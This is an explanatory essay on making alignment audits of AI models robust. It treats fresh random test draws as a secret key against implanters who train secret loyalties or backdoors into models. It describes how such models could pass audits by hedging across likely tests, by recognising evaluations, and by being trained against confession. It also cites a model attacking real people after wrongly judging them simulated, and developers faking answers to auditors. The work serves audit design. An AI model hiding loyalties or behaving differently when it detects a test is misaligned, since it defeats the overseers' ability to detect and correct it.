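# Fresh randomness as the secret key of an alignment audit

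## What a secret key would be in an audit of an AI model

An alignment audit examines a finished AI model for goals and dispositions that its developer did not intend or did not disclose. Auditors put the model in many staged situations, review what it writes and does, and sometimes study its internal computations. AI companies run such audits before they release a model. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an automated agent works from about 700 seed instructions and produces about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher then reviews the reports and the most worrying conversations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a light version of this procedure on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. Within two hours, the researcher correctly identified which of the five were saboteurs,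 although the automated agent alone picked out only one of the three.

None of the three saboteurs had any training in concealment, which Treutlein and colleagues give as the main limitation of their work. Auditors have sometimes overcome concealment too. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective in a model that Marks and colleagues had trained in 2025 to conceal it. An adversary who knows exactly which situations the auditor will stage is a harder case, because they can prepare the model for those situations and leave it unchanged everywhere else. Cryptographers have planned for an enemy who knows their method for more than a century. They keep secret only the key, a short piece of information that they can change whenever they like. It is far from obvious what could serve as the key in an audit of an AI model.

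### The insider's advantage

The implanter is the person or group that trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and the auditor is the party that examines the finished model for such behaviour. The simplest thing to implant is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input called the trigger. The implanter chooses both the trigger and the behaviour in advance. In an example from *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the model writes code with a security hole whenever the prompt mentions the year 2026.

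A secret loyalty is more open-ended. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. In the full form of a secret loyalty, the implanter supplies only a goal and the model works out how to pursue it. Such a model needs some representation of who the principal is and what the principal wants. It also has to recognise when a conversation offers an opportunity to act for the principal, and judge whether taking it would risk detection.

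The range between a plain backdoor and a full loyalty has two dimensions, which *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* calls activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the model acts on its loyalty; those circumstances are the loyalty's activation condition. Action breadth is the extent to which the model chooses its own means. A loyalty that only makes the model insert one particular flaw when given a password is narrow on both dimensions and hardly differs from a backdoor. A loyalty is broad on both if the model looks in every conversation for ways to serve the principal and improvises.

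In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 a fairly narrow secret loyalty to one politician. The models were designed to encourage violence or sabotage in the politician's favour only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on. They did so in about 70 per cent of conversations that met this condition and at most 2.5 per cent of those that didn't. Auditors who did not know the politician's name missed the loyalty.

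Activation breadth determines how many test situations could trigger the loyalty, and action breadth determines whether an auditor would recognise it. A model that decides each time how to act on its loyalty leaves no fixed pattern to search for.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the people most likely to implant a secret loyalty are senior executives and technical leads at AI companies, and people whom states have placed inside those companies, because they have direct access to the training infrastructure and can get around the monitoring. This argument is based on opportunity, and actual cases are scarce. The nearest thing to a case in the position paper is a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. That behavior could arise without anyone planting it.

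Suppose a technical lead at an AI company wants the next model to favour a certain government minister. Late in training, when little training remains that could undo the change, the lead teaches the model to slant its advice in the minister's favour whenever a civil servant asks for help with a decision that affects the minister's standing. Everyone else gets even-handed help. The company then hands the model to an outside auditor. The lead has read the auditor's papers, has a copy of the software, and knows the exact wording of the standard scenarios, so the lead runs the entire audit in private the week before. Wherever the bias shows, the lead trains that behaviour out and runs the audit again. The result is therefore settled before the auditor begins, and ten times as many scenarios would not change that if the lead had those too.

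### Method and key

Cryptographers in this position follow a rule from a French military journal of January 1883. In *La cryptographie militaire*, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six conditions that a cipher for an army in the field should meet. The second is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. In the English version given in Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the system must "not demand secrecy, and … may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". The third condition is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

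Kerckhoffs objected to secrecy in the material part of a cipher system, meaning its tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices, and expressly excluded the key from this objection. His reason was mainly practical rather than mathematical. An army has to give its cipher to many people, and if the cipher depends on secrecy, any engagement in which one of them takes part may compromise it, even if no clerk is corrupt. He also reported that a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his compatriots recapture Mequinenza and Lérida. Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry of war to abandon all secret methods and adopt one that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

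A method here is the part of a system that stays the same between uses. Many people must know it, and replacing it is slow and costly. A key is a small piece of information that picks out one member of a large family of procedures. Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of secrecy in the 1940s, stated the assumption formally, and *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) restates it. The attacker knows every encryption function *E*ₖ and decryption function *D*ₖ, one pair for each possible key *k*, and lacks only the knowledge of which *k* is in use.

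An audit can also have a method and a secret key. The method might be a program that generates test scenarios, together with rules for scoring the answers. The key would then be the random choice that fixes one particular audit, called the draw. The implanter knows the audit distribution, meaning the possible draws and their probabilities, but not which draw will be used.

An auditor could keep the method secret as well as the key, but the audit should not depend on it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that an attacker who first has to find out how a system works has a harder job. But relying on a hidden method gives a false sense of security, and the method escapes the outside scrutiny that would have found its flaws. Secrecy may also be harder to keep when a company audits its own models, as Anthropic does, because the implanter and the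 auditor may share an office and a code repository. An auditor can keep a few unpublished techniques in reserve, but any confidence in the verdict should survive the assumption that the implanter has read about all of them. *Defeating introspection adapters* applies Kerckhoffs's principle to model audits in a similar way, and recommends that auditing researchers write down what their adversary knows, what the adversary can touch, and when.

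### When a secret is legitimate

Machine-learning researchers faced the question of permissible secrets some years earlier, in work on adversarial examples. These are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Researchers proposed many defences, but most failed quickly once somebody designed an attack for that particular defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out rules for testing such defences. Under these rules, a defender should assume that the attacker knows in full how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small amount of information secret, as cryptographers do, but should justify doing so. The secret should generally be easy to replace, meaning that an efficient procedure can produce a new one if the old one leaks. It should also be nonextractable, meaning that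 an attacker who can query the system learns nothing about the secret from the answers.

Their two examples show what the tests rule out. A defence that makes fresh random choices for each input has a legitimate secret, as long as the distribution of those choices is public. Adding one fixed random vector to the output of every classification fails the tests, because an attacker can recover the vector by taking an input whose correct output is easy to predict and subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

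In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) made an early attempt to give a classifier a proper key. They shuffled the pixels of every image into a secret order before it reached the network. On a standard set of handwritten digits, an unprotected classifier had an error rate of 92 to 100 per cent under attack, while the keyed one had an error rate of 9 to 18 per cent under the same attacks. The key only partly meets the standards of Carlini and colleagues. Taran and colleagues concede that an attacker who could see the shuffled images would easily discover the key, so they have to assume that no attacker can see them. The network also has to be retrained for each new key, because it learns from images whose pixels are in one particular order.

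### Five requirements for an audit

An attacker on an image classifier moves last, searching for an input that breaks a model and defence already in place. In an audit, the implanter moves first by building the model, and the auditor then searches for an input. The two tests of Carlini and colleagues still apply, but they are not enough when the order is reversed. A candidate for the key of an audit should meet five requirements.

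1. *The implanter cannot predict it.* A key generator with predictable output is useless, as *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains, because the adversary can compute the same key. In an audit this disqualifies more than weak random number generators. An experienced auditor who thinks up new questions on the day may feel unpredictable and still be an open book to a colleague who has read the last ten audit reports.

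2. *The auditor draws it after the weights are final.* The weights are the numbers that training has set and that make the model what it is. If the auditor chooses the test scenarios in March and the implanter goes on training until May, a leak at any point in between ruins the audit. A leak after the last change to the weights does far less harm, because the implanter no longer has anything to adjust. Developers do keep updating their models after release, so "final" can only refer to one particular version, and an updated version needs a new draw.

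3. *The implanter cannot extract it.* The obvious way to try is repeated submission. An implanter who may hand in one version after another, and who hears each time whether it passed, learns something about a fixed set of tests with every verdict. Test prompts can also leak in a duller way, through the logs of the company's own servers, if the model runs there during the audit.

4. *The auditor can replace it cheaply.* Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget his clause on changing the key. Kerckhoffs himself thought the ability essential and warned against counting on it through the accidents of a long campaign. He also saw what reuse costs: once the enemy has broken one message, every later message in the same key lies open at once. An auditor who spends a year collecting a private set of test cases has a secret of some value, and a strong temptation to use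 it twice.

5. *A different draw changes whether the hidden behaviour shows.* The implanter's model must be such that some draws expose it and others do not, and the implanter must be unable to arrange matters so that all of them come out clean.

### A key that the model can ignore

The demand that the draw make a difference has no counterpart in ordinary encryption, and it is the easiest of the five to overlook. It can be put in symbols. Let *r* be the draw, *D* the audit distribution and *M* the model that the implanter submits. Let *s*(*M*, *r*) equal 1 if the audit with draw *r* brings out the hidden behaviour in a form that the auditor recognises, and 0 if it does not. The probability that the audit exposes the model is then

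*p*(*M*) = Pr[*s*(*M*, *r*) = 1], with *r* drawn from *D*.

The implanter knows *D* and chooses *M*. The formula does not include the number of possible draws. If the auditor picks the scenarios with 128 random bits, the implanter's chance of guessing the exact draw is 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹, which is negligible by cryptographic standards. Yet *p*(*M*) is still zero if the model behaves well on every scenario the generator can produce.

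An attacker on a cipher can also consider all the keys at once. In Shannon's setting, the attacker averages over the whole family of functions to work out how likely each message is, given the intercepted text. If the cipher is perfect, the attacker learns nothing, because every message stays as likely as it was before the interception. Averaging over all possible audits is far more useful to an implanter, because it provides a training target. The implanter samples as many draws from the public distribution as the computing budget allows and trains the model to pass them. This is hedging, which means preparing a model for many possible draws without knowing which one the audit will use.

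Work on image classifiers gives good reason to expect hedging to succeed at least some of the time. Carlini and colleagues warn that an exponentially large space of random choices may not make a defence exponentially harder to attack. An attacker can often build an input that works across a moderate number of those choices, and that input then tends to work for new choices too. Designers of keyed defences now expect this. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a secret string of bits for its defence and tests it against an attacker who knows everything except the string. The attacker treats the string as a random variable with a plausible distribution and plans the attack under that uncertainty.

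The underlying difference between a cipher and an audit is who builds the system. With a cipher, the defender supplies both the machine and the key, and can make sure that a wrong key produces gibberish. An audit's verdict depends on both the random draw and the model, but the implanter builds the model and doesn't have to make it respond to the draw.

In the case of the minister, suppose that the auditor's generator can write a million questions about public policy, all from anonymous members of the public. The auditor secretly draws 2,000 at random the day after the weights are final. The model shades its advice only for civil servants with a real decision in front of them, so it would answer all million questions honestly, and keeping the draw secret would not help the auditor. If the generator also varied the user's occupation, the decision at stake and the officials it affects, some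 draws would meet the activation condition. The technical lead would then have to accept a risk of exposure or train the model to behave in those situations too, which would defeat part of the loyalty's purpose. A model that can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, might spare the lead that choice, because it could behave well under every draw without being prepared for particular ones.

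Even where the draw matters, keeping it secret is worth the trouble only if the model's failures are neither too rare nor too common. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding even one failure. An auditor would face similar odds with a loyalty that activates only under a very narrow condition, however well the auditor guarded the draw. At the other extreme, a model may fail under nearly every draw. The overt saboteurs at Anthropic came close to this, and an auditor could have caught them with a published list of scenarios.

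So key size, which matters a great deal in cryptography, is a poor guide to how useful a key is in an audit. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if one includes every insider with access to training. An auditor who can thoroughly test for only five of the 25, and picks the five at random, has 53,130 possible draws, which would be far too few keys for a cipher. That auditor still has a one in five chance of testing for the right principal. If such a test reveals the loyalty, this small key is more useful than a 128-bit key used on a million harmless questions.

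Four parts of an audit might serve as the key. The auditor can sample the test prompts at random from a public generator once the model is final. The auditor can collect data that the developer never sees, either questions with reference answers or material for training detectors. The auditor can make random changes to the model's weights, internal activations or inputs and check whether its behaviour stays stable. Or the auditor can keep secret which principal, activation condition and kind of favour the audit tests for.

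## Sampling test prompts at random after the model is fixed

The simplest secret key for an audit is a random sample of prompts drawn after the model's weights are final. The implanter can run the public prompt generator beforehand, but will not see the prompts the auditor draws.

If the test prompts come from a fixed list, a technical lead who wants the model to favour a minister can stop as soon as the model answers every listed prompt fairly. The repairs can be shallow, because a model that has in effect memorised a fair answer to each question may still slant its advice when one detail changes. Shallow repairs help little against prompts that nobody has seen. The lead then has to make slanted answers rare across everything the generator might write, including any convincing imitations of civil servants' requests. How well a random sample works depends on the number of prompts and on whether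 the model treats a test like a real request.

### How many prompts it takes

Let *p* be the probability that one randomly drawn prompt brings out the hidden behaviour in a form that the auditor recognises. (The *p*(*M*) of the previous section referred to a whole audit.) One prompt misses the behaviour with probability 1 − *p*. If the auditor draws *n* prompts independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

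1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when *p* is small. The auditor therefore needs about 3,000 prompts for a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 prompts, and about 3 million for one that appears once in a million.

An auditor who sees nothing wrong in 3,000 randomly sampled prompts can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model misbehaves on fewer than about one prompt in 1,000. That may not be reassuring, because a model that acts on its loyalty once in a million conversations, and holds ten million a day, will do so about ten times a day. An audit of 3,000 prompts has a 0.3 per cent chance of catching it.

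Test conversations can easily fail to be independent. Anthropic's automated audits produce about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seed instructions, three per seed. If all 2,100 were independent, the chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one in 1,000 conversations would be 88 per cent. If the three conversations from each seed always came out alike, the audit would effectively contain 700 draws, and the chance would be 50 per cent. A generator that only changes the names and wording in a few dozen stock situations has the same problem on a larger scale.

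Catching a slanted answer depends as much on the reviewer recognizing it as on sampling a prompt that produces it. If a model slants one answer in 100 and the reviewer notices one in ten of those, the probability *p* of catching a slant on any one prompt is one in 1,000.

### Broad and narrow loyalties

Apart from recognition, *p* is the share of prompts that meet the activation condition multiplied by the rate at which the model acts on those prompts. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained acted on their loyalty in about 70 per cent of the conversations that met the condition. If another model is equally reliable and one prompt in 20 meets its condition, *p* is 3.5 per cent, and 85 prompts are enough for 95 per cent confidence. If only one prompt in 100,000 meets the condition, the auditor needs about 428,000. A condition that narrow also reduces the implanter's influence, because the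 model misses most of its chances to help the principal.

In the formula, *p* is the rate at which prompts from the audit distribution meet the condition, which may be quite different from the rate in real use. If a generator produces only exam questions, *p* is zero for the minister's model. If it produces mostly political prompts, it may bring out the bias a hundred times as often as ordinary traffic would. The audit then needs fewer prompts to detect the bias but overstates how often users will meet it. An auditor who wants to make a claim about real use has to measure *p* on prompts that resemble real use, including the things that test writers tend to leave out, such as the user's own files or an hour of earlier conversation.

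### What AuditBench found about varied prompts

*AuditBench* gives some idea of how much the choice of prompts matters. It is a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Nearly all of the results come from versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Its builders implanted each behaviour in two ways, using example conversations that show it or synthetic documents that describe it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any reply, while others appear only in the right context. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

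The auditor in these experiments is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an investigator agent. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens (fragments of words) and then names ten candidate behaviours. It succeeds if a second model judges that one of the ten is right. The builders ran it 16 times on every target with each of 13 sets of tools.

Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. It reliably found flattery and self-promotion, but its questions often failed to elicit the secret loyalty or the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, so it could not report them.

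The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. In all three, an auxiliary model writes a varied batch of prompts, runs the target on each one and gives the agent the results. The tools differ in the kind of text they ask for: a continuation of plain text, the user's next message, or a reply whose opening words the auditor supplied. Without the auxiliary model, the same three techniques did no better than chat, because the agent didn't sample enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it, and when it could supply the opening of a reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

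Petri, an auditing program run with 106 ready-made seed instructions, lowered the success rate slightly, to 30.9 per cent. Most of its seeds concern opportunities for sabotage. Agents given Petri's transcripts found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, down from 60. Many used their few remaining questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. So a narrow set of scenarios can distract an investigator from behaviour that open-ended questions would have revealed.

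Besides providing variety, the best tools worked partly because they took the model out of its role as an assistant. When asked for plain text or for a user's message, a model tends to reproduce its training material. The model that favoured Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An implanter who knows this technique can train the model against it. The hardest targets in *AuditBench* were trained on example conversations and then with a method that penalises confessions. On these targets, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

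The training against confession also reduced what fresh prompts could reveal. *AuditBench* reports that the models that had learned from synthetic documents confessed in response to about 51 per cent of a set of held-out prompts before this training, and about 2 per cent after the stronger of the two methods. The models had never seen those prompts, but training on others of the same kind was enough to cause the drop.

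### When the model recognises a test

The calculations so far assume that a model answers a test prompt as it would answer the same words from a real user. Evaluation awareness undermines this assumption. Drawing new prompts doesn't help if they all share features that identify them as tests, because the model can recognise a test without recognising the particular prompt.

Let *b* be the share of otherwise revealing test prompts on which the model recognises the test and behaves well. The rate at which prompts expose the model falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *b*), so the auditor needs 1/(1 − *b*) times as many prompts. If *b* is 0.96, the auditor needs 25 times as many, which raises the 3,000 prompts to 75,000 and the 3 million to 75 million. If *b* is 1, no number of test prompts will expose the model.

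Even the factor of 25 is optimistic, because it depends on the model recognising each prompt independently of the others. Suppose that all the prompts share one giveaway, such as the name of a fictitious company, and that the model has a 96 per cent chance of having learned to detect it. The model then recognises either every prompt or none, so the auditor's chance of success is at most 4 per cent, however large the sample.

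Current models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records in each category of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38 per cent of conversations with real users. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

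These numbers favour the implanter. A loyal model that acted only when it judged a conversation to be real would miss about 5 per cent of its opportunities and expose itself in about 1 per cent of the tests that could otherwise catch it, so the auditor would need at least 90 times as many prompts. A model in the middle of a task would probably be somewhat worse at telling tests from real conversations, because in the experiment a separate copy read the complete record and answered a direct question about it.

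In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models similar questions about 746 records of tests and real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best.

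*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found the distinction inside models. Its probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined. This ability may emerge without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training went on. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

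An auditor can't rely on a model to mention that it has noticed a test. In Williams and colleagues' alignment tests, between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of cases had GPT-5.2 writing in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, although it could identify nearly all such tests when asked. Kumari reports a similar concern in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

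Reading the reasoning may also become less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). These monitors typically read both the system's actions and its written reasoning. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute expected.

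None of these measurements gives a value for *b*, because a model can consider that a conversation might be a test without behaving differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) makes the general point that a model can internally represent the difference between a test and real use while its outputs stay the same.

When awareness of being tested does change a model's behaviour, it can affect it in either direction. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research found the effect an auditor fears. When they removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, the model took more covert actions, and when they added such remarks, it took fewer.

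Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse. They compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the test. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but its idea of what the evaluation measured did. Agents that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

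An incident at the UK institute supports the same conclusion. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them.

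These results should reassure an auditor who is looking for faults that arose by accident. They are much less reassuring about an implanter, who can deliberately train the model to stay honest in tests and serve the principal in real use. The audit's own generator supplies as many example tests as the implanter wants, and an insider may have logs of real use to train on alongside them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment even of an ordinary model, because the model so often said that it was in a test.

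### Drawing the prompts from real use

If the telltale features come from invented prompts, auditors can avoid them by using real prompts. Williams and colleagues call their version of this deployment simulation. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and let the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases.

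Replaying real conversations constrains the implanter in a way that a better generator of artificial prompts does not. The implanter may know the audit distribution perfectly, since it is what users ask, but a model that behaves well across all of it has no loyalty in practice. To keep the loyalty and still pass, the model has to detect some difference between replayed and live conversations, and there are far fewer such differences than between artificial prompts and live conversations. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. In traditional alignment tests, the model voiced awareness at least 67 times as often as in real traffic.

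The method has also found a fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers established only in retrospect that an audit of a simulated deployment would have revealed this before release. This is a single, fairly common fault that nobody had tried to hide. The simulation underestimated how common the fault would be in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. An auditor who trusted such a forecast would sample about 20 times as many conversations as needed to find the fault, or dismiss it as negligible.

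The sample's exclusions can matter more than its size. The ChatGPT sample excludes business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A ministry might well use the model in one of these ways. If the technical lead made the loyalty depend on a confidential memo that the civil servant had attached, *p* would be zero under this distribution, as it was with the exam questions. Removing personal details could similarly hide a loyalty that depends on who the user is. An auditor can widen the sample to include such traffic, but privacy rules and contracts may prevent this.

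Agents that use tools are harder to test, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems would risk the harm the audit is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulator the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a model was shown a real and a simulated record and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as guessing. Without those aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time.

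That near-perfect result may not last. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial, and gives inconsistent tool responses as one clue. An implanter with access to the simulator could also train the model specifically to find the simulator's flaws, which would test the simulator harder than a general-purpose model did.

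Outside auditors face a further difficulty because the logs belong to the developer. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They ran three models on 100,000 of these conversations each. The estimated rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent traffic. WildChat is therefore useful for estimating ordinary misbehaviour, but the implanter can also download it and train the model on those exact conversations. Old conversations also mention old events and software, which a newer model could learn to treat as signs of a test. Recent private conversations are better on both counts, especially if they took place after the weights became final. An outsider who obtains some must still keep them from the developer, even though the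 developer's servers answer them, and can't count on using them twice.

A purely random sample of real use is still likely to miss rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at about three conversations in 100,000. By the formula above, seeing a behaviour that common takes about 100,000 conversations. They also concede that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance is a little under 10 per cent.

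Artificial prompts aimed at a suspected loyalty can therefore be a better choice than real conversations, even if the model recognises nearly all of them as tests. Suppose that one in 100 targeted prompts meets the activation condition, compared with one in 100,000 real conversations, and that the model always acts on the loyalty when the condition is met unless it suspects a test. If it recognises 98.9 per cent of the targeted prompts and mistakes 5.38 per cent of the real conversations for tests, the auditor needs about 27,000 targeted prompts or about 317,000 real conversations.

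As a compromise, the auditor can search the logs for real conversations of the suspicious kind and sample at random from those. Williams and colleagues propose something similar for rare failures. They would oversample the conversations most likely to produce misbehaviour and then correct the estimated rate for the bias. In the minister's case, the auditor might sample only requests by officials about pending decisions. The prompts would stay realistic, but *p* would rise only if the auditor had guessed roughly whom the model serves and when.

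## Hiding the questions and the reference answers from the developer

Drawing the prompts after the weights are final does not help if the developer can change the answers. Outside auditors often have to query a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can read each prompt before returning an answer. Meta has shown how much a company can do once it knows what its inspectors look at.

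Anyone can search Meta's adverts by keyword in its public Ad Library. In 2024 Japanese regulators used the library as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams. According to a Reuters investigation of internal documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted adverts that looked fraudulent, so that regulators, investigators and journalists would not find them. A memo recorded fewer than 100 such adverts in the final week and none in the last four days. Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

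Meta replied that this was not misleading, because the deleted adverts disappeared from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions were real, but the regulators were using a few searches to judge all of Meta's advertising, and Meta had cleaned up the results of those searches more thoroughly than the rest of its adverts. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a fuller copy of the same investigation, adds that Meta then tried to predict regulators' searches in other countries, building keyword lists "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

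An AI developer can leave its model unchanged and falsify only the replies that go to the auditor, which is an easier option than Meta had. Most formal work on this problem concerns fairness audits, where the auditor's measure is simple enough to allow exact results.

### The measure in a fairness audit

Suppose that a bank's model approves or rejects loans. It satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of applicants in two groups, such as men and women. The gap is

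*d* = Pr[approve | group 1] − Pr[approve | group 0].

If the model approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, the gap *d* is 0.10. The auditor estimates *d* from a set of test applications and passes the model if the estimated gap, in either direction, is no larger than a tolerance *ε*.

This measure is easy to cheat because it depends only on how many applicants in each group the model approves, not on whether the approvals are sensible. A developer can pass by approving a few more women, or rejecting a few more men, only among the applicants on the auditor's list.

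### When the developer knows what the auditor expects

To notice falsified answers, an auditor needs some idea of what genuine ones would look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) calls this the auditor's prior and defines it as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to find, given what the auditor knows about the task. The auditor then checks that the answers are fair and that a model in the expected set could have produced them.

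The developer's real model is assumed to belong to the expected set, so the auditor never accuses an honest developer of lying. The set is also assumed to contain at least one fair model, since otherwise the auditor could fail the developer without asking anything.

Under these assumptions, a developer that knows the expected set can always pass. It also knows the definition of fairness, so it can work out which of the expected models are fair, and at least one is. The developer sends the auditor the answers of one of these fair models, which pass both checks, and keeps serving its users with the original model. This works whether the auditor built the expected set from a public benchmark, a published model or a theory about the developer's software.

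Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore want the auditor to collect a private set of cases with reference answers. The expected set consists of all models whose error on those cases stays below some threshold. In their worst case, the developer sees all the questions at once and knows they come from the auditor, but does not know the reference answers. Its best strategy is to start from its own model's answers and change as few as possible until the gap disappears. Ordinary software for repairing unfair models does much the same thing, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used four repair methods as attacks.

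Their theorem on how often the auditor detects this has a geometric interpretation. Each complete list of answers is a point in space. The expected lists form a ball around the reference answers, with the error threshold as its radius, and the fair lists form a flat surface that cuts through the ball. The developer starts with a list inside the ball and moves it to the nearest point on the flat surface. If that point is outside the ball, the auditor detects the manipulation.

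If every starting point in the ball is equally likely, the detection rate depends on the number of questions and on the distance from the reference answers to the surface, as a fraction of the ball's radius. When the surface only just touches the ball, the auditor detects every manipulation. When the reference answers are fair, the surface runs through the centre of the ball, so the shortest route to it always ends inside the ball and the auditor detects nothing. Private reference answers are therefore useful only where a fair-looking set of answers would differ from the expected one.

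The experiments suggest that a developer often has a lot of room to cheat. One group of models looked at photographs of celebrities and predicted features such as whether the person was smiling. Another used census data from Minnesota to predict whether somebody had a job. The developer could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between men and women, or between people recorded as white alone and everyone else. With almost all the attacks, it could hide the original unfairness completely. Honest models already disagreed with roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the reference labels, so some extra disagreement did not stand out.

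Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they could train, and increased the audit from 100 questions to 5,000. The unfairness that the developer could hide fell to zero only in the smiling task. In the other three cases, the developer could still hide some of it from even the largest audits. Smiling is easy to judge, so honest models all reach about the same accuracy and the auditor can set a tight threshold.

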